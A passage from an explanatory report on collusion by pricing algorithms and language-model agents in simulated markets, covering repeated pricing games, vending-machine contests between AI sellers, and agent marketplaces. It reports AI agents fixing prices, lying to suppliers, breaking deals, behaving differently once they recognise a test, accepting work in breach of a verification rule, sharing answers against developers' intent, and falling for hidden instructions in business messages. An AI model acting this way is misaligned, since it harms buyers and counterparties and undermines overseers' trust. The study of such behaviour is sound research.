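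Algorithms that had simply failed to discover lower prices would have no reason to behave like this. They might ignore the cut, or find the lower price profitable and stay there. The test therefore shows that ignorance alone doesn't keep the price high, at least for these algorithms in this market. It doesn't show that a company would let its software experiment for so long, or that the strategy would do well against a cleverer rival. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) write in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that competitors could easily exploit the older kind of algorithm.

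Both explanations can be right, under different conditions. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that use Q-learning to trade on private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily, the market price soon reflects what they know and their profit disappears. They earn more as a group if they all trade less, and the algorithms learned to trade less in two ways.

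In the first, when the market price moved more than restrained trading could explain, the algorithms all traded heavily for a while. This punished any algorithm that had cheated by trading too aggressively. The strategy requires a price that reveals cheating clearly, so it appeared only when there was little random trading by others and when prices did not already reflect most of the available information.

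In the second mechanism, which needs no punishment, algorithms learn to undervalue risky trades. Suppose a large order earns either 10 or −4 with equal probability, while a small order always earns 2. The large order earns more on average, 3, but an algorithm that tries it and loses may cut its estimate below 2 and go back to small orders. That low estimate can last forever because the algorithm stops placing large orders, whereas an estimate that is too high gets corrected as the algorithm keeps placing them. Algorithms therefore abandon risky, aggressive trades more often than they should. When every speculator's algorithm has this bias, they all trade cautiously and profit from one another's caution. This mechanism still works in noisy markets where the alarm fails.

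Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard software that fails to optimise. But when competing firms' software shares this failure, each firm can earn more than it would if the software competed competently, so an owner who sees only the profits has no reason to replace it.

### Early language-model sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the two-firm logit market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, but the instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a program.

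Prices rose above the competitive level of 1.47 under both prompts the researchers compared. One prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other stated that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, although the second added no information that GPT-4 lacked. A shopkeeper could easily write either sentence without thinking about competitors. When asked through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the model said it would not.

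Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 0.04, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. This is better evidence than the plans alone, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Plans to avoid price wars account for only part of the effect, though, because only 239 of more than 88,000 planning sentences mentioned a price war.

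They also looked for punishment in ordinary play. Under the first prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, the agent's own price was about 1 cent lower in the next. Agents also stayed close to their own previous price, so a lasting 10-cent cut would eventually lower the other firm's price by about 2 cents, which is a weak deterrent. If each firm knew that the other would match only a fifth of its price changes, each would do best to charge about 1.56. These agents earned close to monopoly profits, which requires a much higher price. They may react more sharply to a large cut than to the small changes that make up most of the data. If they don't, habit probably does more than fear of retaliation to keep the price up.

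In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment under the first prompt with a more recent model, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. It behaved similarly, with an average price of 1.79 and a calculated collusion index of 0.43.

### Four models in eleven markets

In all but one of Fish and colleagues' experiments, both sellers had the same model and the same prompt, but real competitors are likely to buy their software from different companies. Lee tested how much using different models matters by filling the four-firm market with cheap models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. He set their reasoning to the minimum and gave them all the same short prompt. Each market ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the table covers the last 50 periods. In the mixed pairs, each model ran two of the four firms.

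| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
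| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The first four rows differ only in the model, so the tendency to collude varies between language models. It varies even among models from the same developer. GPT-5 nano never settled on a price, while GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 held prices up in the two-firm market.

In the GPT row, the average price was well above what a monopolist would charge, and most of these markets drifted to a price of around 3, where almost nobody buys. The index score of −0.15 would on its own suggest fierce competition, so the index needs a second measure beside it.

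Four of the Gemini runs are the clearest cases of firms setting a high price by mistake. Every Gemini firm opened at exactly 3.00, and in those runs all four firms stayed there. At that price 93% of potential buyers buy nothing and each firm earns 0.034. A firm that alone cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned 0.54, sixteen times as much. The threat of permanent competition couldn't have deterred it, because each firm would earn 0.0815 under competition, more than it earned at 3.00. Yet the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. DeepSeek agents wrote of tacit collusion even in runs that ended near the competitive price. An investigator searching the agents' notes would therefore find many admissions of collusion, including some from sellers that weren't colluding.

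Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a gap that could be due to chance. Whether mixing helped the sellers depended on the combination of models. Gemini and Claude did better together than either did alone, and two Gemini firms raised a market of DeepSeek sellers from 0.24 to 0.73. Claude and DeepSeek together scored below the average of their single-model markets.

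Lee traces this to the first 30 periods. Claude always opened at 2.50, and both it and Gemini then lowered their prices as rivals undercut them. After period 30 the two models almost stopped changing their prices, and the market stayed roughly where it was. In markets with Gemini, prices started higher and ended higher. DeepSeek kept cutting its price, which pulled Claude's down before it settled. In the market with one of each, a single Gemini firm faced three rivals that mostly opened lower, and half the runs finished near the competitive price.

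This account fits the pattern, but the evidence for any one pairing is weak. After Lee corrects for testing seven mixing effects, none remains significant on his main test, though the drop in the market with one of each remains significant on a second test. The effect of GPT on stability is much clearer. Only 11 of 100 runs with a GPT firm settled, compared with 102 of 120 without one.

### Why the model that raises the price collects less

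Gemini raised the price in its mixed markets with Claude and DeepSeek and earned less than its partner in both. In the market with DeepSeek, Gemini's firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. If two firms charge 1.85 and two charge 1.79, each lower-priced firm sells 27% more than each higher-priced firm at a margin only 7% lower, so it earns 0.197 while each higher-priced firm earns 0.167.

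A Gemini firm could have matched the lower price and earned 0.187. But after period 30, Gemini responded to only 22% of new undercuts by cutting its own price, so the gap lasted for the rest of the run. Economists have long called the same arrangement among human firms *price leadership*, in which one firm keeps its price high and loses sales, while its followers price just below it and take the extra customers.

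Fish and colleagues found the same division when both agents were GPT-4. One agent had the prompt that led to high prices, and the other had the prompt about undercutting. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the second agent charged less than the first and made more money.

Owners who understand this have an awkward choice of software. Suppose one company picks the model for two of the four sellers and a second company picks it for the other two. Lee's results give the first company these scores on the collusion index:

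| | Other company picks Gemini | Other company picks DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| **Pick DeepSeek** | 0.87 | 0.24 |

The people who buy the agents are also playing a game of chicken. Each would like to own the follower, but if both do, most of the extra profit disappears.

Regulators also face the problem that the firm whose software raises the price may benefit least, and that most of the gain may go to a firm that never raised a price.

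### What the agent sees and remembers

A language model's context can determine how hard it competes. *How language model agents reshape price competition* compares two pricing agents that run on Gemini 3 Flash. A *detailed-history* agent reads every price that both firms charged in the last 100 periods and sets a new price each period. A *summary* agent reads a summary of how its own prices have performed. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigns a probability to each of 21 prices, and a program draws each period's price from those probabilities until the next update.

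Pairs of detailed-history agents kept prices high even where the cheapest seller takes every customer, and buyers got only 15% of the total gains from trade. Pairs of summary agents soon cut their prices almost to the competitive level, and buyers got 95%.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers began with detailed-history agents in the two-firm logit market and changed one thing at a time. Prices stayed at about the monopoly level when the agents chose from 21 prices, gave probabilities instead of a single price, or saw a shorter history. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary each roughly halved the increase over the competitive level. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete summary setup left only 13% of the increase. The researchers ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the order of these effects is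 more reliable than their size.

This goes against the paper's suggestion, mentioned earlier, that seeing rivals' prices made coordination harder. The agents' notes point to a possible reason. Between 96% and 99% of notes discussed the other seller when agents had full histories and visible rivals, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and hidden rivals. If an agent raises its price and its rival doesn't follow at once, a summary records only that the higher price earned less, while a full history may show the rival raising its price two periods later.

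The type of rival also matters. Summary agents took more than 70% of the profit against four standard learners over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. A detailed-history agent did badly against a fast learner that could use the agent's price to work out what each of its own prices would have earned. The learner stayed one or two steps below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit until the agent abandoned that price after about 200 periods and both prices fell.

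When agents with different setups met, one often kept its price high while the other undercut it. In one run, a detailed-history agent charged the highest possible price in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival, which chose from a summary but could see the agent's prices, matched that price two thirds of the time and went one step lower the rest of the time. The rival split the market when it matched the price and took all of it when it went lower, which gave it 66% of the profit. When the researchers hid the agent's price from the rival, prices cycled and averaged less, though still about twice the competitive level.

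Each of these mixed markets ran once, and the agent that took most of the profit differed between models. When a detailed-history agent competed with one that set a single price from a summary, the summary agent took 86% of the profit with Gemini. With GPT-5.6 Terra reasoning at medium length, the detailed-history agent took 96%. Lee's ranking of who profits from whom may therefore be specific to his models and prompt, even if an unequal split is common.

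### Do differences between sellers break collusion?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that differences between sellers generally do. Their theory has two parts. Collusion needs every firm to be patient, so one impatient firm is enough to end it. It also needs firms to notice cheating. Let C be a firm's profit from colluding, D its profit in the period when it cheats, N its competitive profit and ρ (rho) the probability that its rival detects the cut. Colluding is worthwhile if

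δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the two-firm logit market, each firm earns a profit of 0.34 (C) when both charge the monopoly price and 0.22 (N) when they compete. A firm that makes the most profitable price cut while its rival holds the monopoly price earns 0.41. If the rival is certain to notice the cut, holding the monopoly price is worthwhile only when the firm's discount factor δ, the weight it puts on next period's profit, is at least 0.39. If the rival notices only one cut in four, the threshold rises to 0.72. If the rival never notices, cutting is more profitable however patient the firm is.

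They tested both ideas with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They prompted some agents to value future profit and others to ignore it. In a separate test, one of two patient agents couldn't see the other's prices. They then repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini. For each average price, the table adds the collusion index that would result if both firms charged it.

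| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 price | Implied index | GPT-5-mini price | Implied index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient and informed | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One impatient | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| One can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |

The DeepSeek-R1 results fit the theory that differences between sellers weaken collusion. Making one seller impatient removes almost half of the extra profit, and hiding one seller's prices from the other removes more than half. Keppo and colleagues also treat the GPT-5-mini results as confirmation, because the price again falls when the sellers differ. But two patient GPT-5-mini agents had set prices far above the monopoly level and were earning little more than they would have under competition. A mismatch between the agents lowered the price to almost exactly the monopoly level, which benefited both buyers and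 sellers. Whether a difference between sellers disrupts collusion or improves it can therefore depend on whether they start above or below the monopoly price.

When a patient DeepSeek-R1 agent was paired with a smaller version of itself, prices took more than twice as long to settle as they did between two equal agents, but ended almost as high, at 1.78. The larger model set the price level early on. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, it then moved to 1.75 while the smaller model stayed near 1.80, so the leader ended up as the cheaper seller, the reverse of Gemini's position in Lee's markets.

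Prices never settled within 1,000 periods when DeepSeek-R1 competed against a Q-learning agent that had finished its training, and they ended at 1.51. They ended at 1.58 when the Q-learner was still adapting. The language model kept trying to hold a steady price, while the Q-learner kept jumping between prices. GPT-5 nano had a similar effect on stability in Lee's experiment. Instability doesn't guarantee low prices, since the unstable markets of Gemini and GPT averaged 2.06.

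More sellers should also make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measure all of these against the competitive price for *two* sellers, though, and that price falls as firms enter. With the right benchmark for each market, the figures look different:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
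|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

With three sellers, the price reached the monopoly level exactly. With five, prices did not settle, but even the lowest final price was about 15% above the competitive level, not 3%. Collusion weakens beyond three sellers, as it did for Q-learning, but less than the original percentages suggest.

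The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In all of them, some groups of language models keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, and a seemingly minor change can move the price substantially. Keppo and colleagues mostly varied factors that affect the incentive to cheat, such as patience and the chance of getting caught. Lee varied the model but gave every seller the same goal and information, so his sellers differed mainly in their habits, which can fit together well or badly. Claims that diversity protects buyers therefore need to specify the kind of diversity.

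The studies disagree more seriously about what keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues found that sellers punished price cuts, and Fish and colleagues found a weaker version of this. In Lee's markets, the most collusive models seldom retaliated once prices had settled, and prices stayed high because no seller changed its price. Such a market is more fragile than a cartel that punishes price cuts, because a newcomer could undercut it for a long time before anyone responded. If no newcomer arrives, buyers pay the same in either case.

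### Evidence from petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, and it mostly concerns software older than language models. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, many of which adopted pricing software from about 2017. They couldn't observe which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had, according to Lee and to Keppo and colleagues.

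One would expect that pattern if the programs learned to avoid undercutting each other. If the software only helped a station understand its customers better, the first station to use it should have gained something even as the only adopter. But the programs' strategies can't be seen in the data, and nobody could make one station cut its price to test whether the other would punish it. Speed is another possible cause. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices can rise for all sellers when one can change its price faster than the others. A slower rival has little to gain from a price cut that the faster seller will match within minutes.

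The German result shows only that both stations needed an algorithm to collude, though Keppo and colleagues read it as a sign that the algorithms must be similar. In Lee's study, firms run by Gemini and Claude, which come from different developers, earned profits closer to the monopoly level than any group of identical sellers did. Two stations with software from rival vendors might therefore collude just as well as two with the same software.

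## Agreements and bargains between agents that can communicate

The software at each of two petrol stations can only watch the other station's prices, so a station that raises its price must wait to see whether its rival follows. Agents that can exchange messages can settle this in advance. They can propose a price, promise to charge it, threaten a rival that charges less, and lie about what they have done or plan to do.

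Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it does not change any agent's payoffs or bind the sender. Cheap talk can therefore affect the outcome only by changing what the other agents expect.

### What a message can change

When agents want the same outcome, changing what they expect of each other is often enough to reach it. In the data-format game, each agent gets 5 if both choose the new format and nothing if they choose different ones. If one agent announces that it will choose the new format and its partner believes it, the agent does best to keep its word, so nobody needs to enforce it.

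An agent that promises to cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma has no incentive to keep its promise. If its partner doesn't believe the promise and defects, the agent gains 1 by defecting too. If the partner believes it and cooperates, the agent gains 2 by defecting, so being believed doubles its incentive to break the promise.

A threat is believable if the agent would still want to carry it out when the time came. In the earlier example of two vending machines, each bottle costs the seller $1.50 and all 100 daily buyers go to the cheaper machine. A seller's threat to match any price cut is believable because, if its rival cut the price from $2.15 to $2.14, the seller would keep half the customers by matching and lose them all by staying at $2.15. A threat to sell at $1.40 is less believable because the seller would lose 10 cents on every bottle.

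Lies work by changing what the other side believes about its own options. On day 6 of one single-seller run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for sodas. It was paying $1.35 and had asked for a discount to $1.00 but hadn't received it. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which rules out ordinary memory lapses.

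Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice lies by having one agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one eventually contradicted an honest one, whereas a supplier that hears one quote from one customer has nothing to compare it with.

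Honest agents can also fail to inform one another. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options and then voted. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among the agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. No agent gained by hiding anything, so the failure came from agents that kept quiet or gave way to an apparent consensus.

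### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic also ran a *Bertrand* game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each game had between three and eight agents, which all paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

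In theory, such a floor should be harder to hold with more sellers. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of π at the agreed price, and one that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of it for one round. If everyone then competes the profit away for good, keeping to the floor is worthwhile when

(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is again the probability of another round. The minimum is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Anthropic doesn't break its results down by group size or give the number of broken floors, so the game shows how quickly agents reach an agreement and rather little about how long they keep one.

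Without any direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is thinner, because sellers in fierce competition would also match to the penny, at a price just above 10. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above 10 the matching price was, and Anthropic doesn't give that figure. A board that everyone can read is still a channel of a kind, because one seller can post a higher price and wait to see who follows, much as sellers without messages do. In separate evaluation runs, some agents have also gone outside the channels people planned for them and shared answers with one another against their developers' intent.

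### Vending-Bench Arena from February to June

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena is the best-documented series of contests between agents that can make deals. Andon Labs describes it as a version of the single-seller test in which every agent runs its own vending machine at the same location. In the single-seller test, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its spot and has to close if it misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Agents in the arena may cooperate and trade, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. Its description of the rules includes no way to make a promise binding.

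In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed as a seller against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Inc., it emailed one rival that it was coordinating prices with GPT-5.2, which went by "Owen Johnson", at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and asked the rival to charge similar prices. A partial cartel needs the remaining sellers to join because any of them could take its customers by charging slightly less. Futurism quotes Opus 4.6 as saying "My pricing coordination worked!" after the price of water rose to $3.

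The same agent was working against its partners when they bought stock. It directed them to expensive suppliers, kept its own cheap suppliers secret and later denied having done so. It also sold KitKats and Snickers at a large markup to rivals that were desperate for stock. These tactics are compatible with a price agreement, which raises every seller's revenue, while a rival's higher costs hurt only the rival. Those higher costs may even protect the agreement, since a seller that pays $2.00 for water can't profitably cut its price below that.

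Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models. In June the company tested it against GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, across five runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Fable 5 finished behind both, as the price leaders in Lee's markets did.

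In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two models equally likely to form cartels would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the difference is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as high.

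### How the incentive to deal changes during a run

In one of the June runs, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, a series of one-cent price cuts had squeezed both it and a rival, and it considered proposing a price agreement after all, under the name of "market stabilization". Its instructions hadn't changed, but the price war had made an agreement more valuable. The two-machine example shows by how much:

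| Price both sellers now charge | Daily profit of each | Gain to each from a deal at $2.15 | Gain from undercutting by a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.15 | $32.50 | $0 | $31.50 |
| $2.00 | $25.00 | $7.50 | $24.00 |
| $1.80 | $15.00 | $17.50 | $14.00 |
| $1.60 | $5.00 | $27.50 | $4.00 |

As the price falls, the sellers have more to gain from a deal and less from further undercutting. Both may therefore be sincere when they agree to return to $2.15. But once prices are back at that level, each seller can gain $31.50 by breaking the agreement, far more than it could have gained by cutting its price again on the day they agreed.

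The July contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 followed this pattern when Sol undercut its own $2.15 price floor by a cent. Opus 5 could then no longer sell any water without breaking the deal.

Whether a price cut like Sol's is worthwhile depends on how long the other seller takes to respond and how much of the year is left. Suppose that in the two-machine example the victim matches the new price the next day and both sellers then stay at $2.14. The cheat gains $31.50 on the first day and loses 50 cents on every day after that. Cheating on the first day of a 365-day year leaves it $150.50 worse off. It breaks even if it waits until day 302, and any later cut leaves it better off. If the victim checks prices only once a week, the cheat gains $31.50 on each of seven days instead of one, so even a cut on the first day of the year leaves it $41.50 better off.

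This calculation assumes that the two sellers don't restore the floor. If they restore it after a single day at $2.14, the cheat keeps almost all of its gain and can cheat again. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) attributes 11 broken agreements to Opus 5 and three to the other two models combined. An agent can break that many only if others keep making agreements with it, and in each new game its rivals have no record of what it did in the last one. Anthropic similarly says that agents in general enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

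Trade between rivals can also reduce what a seller gains by breaking a price agreement, because the supplier profits from its rival's sales. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could influence the competitor's prices. Suppose one of the two sellers supplies the other with water at $1.80 a bottle. At $2.15, the supplier now earns $32.50 from its own machine and another $15 from its rival's purchases. Undercutting still brings in $64 but ends the wholesale trade, so the gain from cheating falls from $31.50 to $16.50. The supplier can also threaten to stop deliveries. Buyers are worse off both because the agreement is more likely to hold and because the rival can no longer afford to charge less than $1.80.

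### Did the cartels make money?

The Japanese news site TechFeed gives the balances from the July arena as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, which puts Opus 5 second. Several reports, including one in Vending Times, name Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, and TechRepublic calls that figure a record for competitive vending. But Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,181.87 as Opus 5's average when it runs a machine alone.

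In September, Andon Labs ran four arena games between GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. None of the models colluded, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the games. The table shows each model's average from a separate test, in which it had no rivals, alongside its balance in the arena.

| Model | Alone | In the arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
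| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

If the price agreements had worked well, competition should have cost the July sellers less than the September ones. Instead, it cost Sol about as much as it cost GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and it cost Opus 5 more than any other seller. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, and Opus 5's results when alone vary by about $2,000 either way. But the result is consistent with the record of broken deals, since a price floor that lasts a day does little for profits.

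### Bargains between buyers and sellers

A buyer who bargains with a seller has a say in the deal, unlike the customers of a cartel. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $20 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $50. Any price in between leaves both better off, so their incentives align on making the trade. Their incentives collide over the price, because each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. Such a deal is also easier to keep than a price floor, because the two sides have few obligations left to break once they have exchanged the lamp and the money.

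In December 2025 Anthropic set up a market of this kind among its staff in San Francisco, according to HEAL Security's *Claude AI Agents Close 186 Deals in Anthropic’s Marketplace Experiment*. Anthropic gave each of the 69 employees in the experiment, called Project Deal, a budget of $100 in gift cards. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that Claude first asked the employees what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they would like their agent to negotiate. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and haggled in the office's Slack, a workplace messaging service.

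Anthropic's AI agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, about $22 each. The employees honoured the deals afterwards, so the agents were bargaining over real belongings. Everyone in this main market had Anthropic's most advanced model. Three other markets tested variations, and *Anthropic's AI Agents Close 186 Real Deals for $4K+* reports that people with more advanced models got better terms, but users did not notice the difference.

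This changes the incentives of the people who choose the agents. In the lamp example, a seller with a stronger agent might get $40 instead of $35. The buyer was willing to pay $50, so they are still pleased with the purchase and have no reason to suspect that a better agent would have saved them $5. If the buyer finds out and upgrades too, the price may return to $35 while both sides pay for the more expensive model. The owners would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, at least if a stronger agent only shifts the price. A stronger agent may also find trades that a weaker one would miss, in which case the upgrade benefits both sides.

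The participants were colleagues who had chosen to take part. They had a reason to honour their deals because they would see one another again, which may not be true of strangers on a classifieds site. The sums were also small, and nobody had much reason to attack another person's agent.

In the main experiments of Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation released in November 2025, agents for 100 customers searched among agents for 300 businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for orders such as meals. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search turned up the right businesses. However, all the models strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A business facing such customers therefore gains more from spending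 money on faster replies than on better meals.

Unequal strength between agents had a different effect in this simulation than in Project Deal. Some businesses used false credentials or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Some models resisted nearly all of these tactics, but others could be led to send their payments to the manipulative business. A customer with one of these weaker agents risks much more than a slightly worse price. However, the customers and businesses were synthetic, and the businesses did not adapt between sales, so the simulation can't show whether sellers would learn to exploit hasty buyers or whether buyers would learn to wait.

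### Do agents that know they are in a simulation reveal anything about deployment?

TechRepublic cautions that the July result does not prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business. The models' reasoning gives this caution some support. Fable 5, for example, considered withholding a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

Claude Fable 5.2 went further and recognised the test itself. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it remembered reading the benchmark's paper, including that every product had a price elasticity and a reference price. When a supplier closed, the model took it for a trap, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, haggled weakly and came twelfth. Awareness of a test can thus make an agent more timid as well as more ruthless, so researchers cannot correct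 for it by assuming that real behaviour would be better.

Awareness of being in a simulation also can't explain everything the models did. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had believed that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel in the same arena where Fable 5 proposed them. The contests are therefore fair evidence that models differ in how they treat an opportunity to collude, but they are a poor guide to how often any of them would collude when running a real shop.

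A developer's other tests may be no better guide to how honestly a model treats its user's competitors. According to TechFeed, Anthropic said just before the July results became public that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true if a model is honest with the person it works for but much less honest with that person's competitors.

The most direct remedy is to run the same contest with and without clues that it is a test, and compare how many agreements the agents propose and break. Another is to give agents real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up companies and compete to make the most profit. So far these companies have attracted too few customers for collusion to be worthwhile. One of them, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177 by early December 2026.

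## How past incentives persist through training, selection and memory

An agent that joins a cartel may be responding to current profits, or it may have learned a habit of colluding when collusion was profitable. An owner who wants it to stop needs to know which, because changing the payoffs should stop an agent that responds to current incentives but may do little to stop one that acts from habit.

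Suppose a vending agent has held its price at $2.15 for months because its rival punished every cut. The rival's owner then permanently fixes that machine's price at $2.15 and announces it. The agent could now earn $31.50 more a day by charging a cent less, and the rival could not retaliate. If the agent knows this and still charges $2.15, it has a disposition to hold the price, and its history explains its behaviour better than its current payoffs do.

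Past incentives can keep affecting an agent through its transcript or notes, which an operator can delete in seconds, or through its weights, which usually stay the same for weeks or months until the developer trains a new version. Selection also preserves their influence by changing which agents are in the population. If operators copied whichever agents earned the most last year, most of this year's agents will behave as those did, even if no agent learned anything.

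### Collusion after the reward stops

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests memory most directly. Two copies of a language model, named Alice and Bob, each check a short piece of code for bugs, exchange messages about their work, and then accept or reject each other's result. An agent may accept only if it has seen the complete log of the other's work. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

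The reward favours breaking the rule. An agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges whether the other agent's work is right, and another 10 if the other agent correctly judges its work. If Alice thinks Bob's work has a 90% chance of being right, accepting it earns her an average of 9 points for her verdict and rejecting it earns 1, so her incentive to accept is 8 points. Cahyono calls an episode collusive when both agents accept.

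Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. The branches share the same past, so differences between them can't come from how the collusion began. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards, across 15 histories for each model.

| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
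|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward without telling the agents removes only the feedback. An agent that doesn't know about the change has no reason to behave differently, so the second row is weak evidence of a habit. The third row is much stronger evidence because, after the notice, agents earn no reward whether they accept or reject, and the rule still requires them to reject. Pairs that had never received a reward faced the same payoffs and never both accepted, so the difference must come from the agents' history.

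One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward had ended, reminded itself to "still follow protocol", and then accepted, although the protocol required it to reject. It seems more likely that the agent was mistaken about what the rule allowed than that it decided to defy it, but a single excerpt can't show how common this was.

The penalty is a weak test because agents that kept accepting gave up very little. If Alice is 90% sure of Bob's work, a 10-point penalty changes the incentive to accept from +8 to −2, and if she is certain, it changes the incentive to zero. The message naming the violation did not change the payoffs, yet GPT-6-Luna's rate fell from 66% to 19%, so the model must have responded to the explanation rather than the size of the penalty.

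### Which part of the memory carries it

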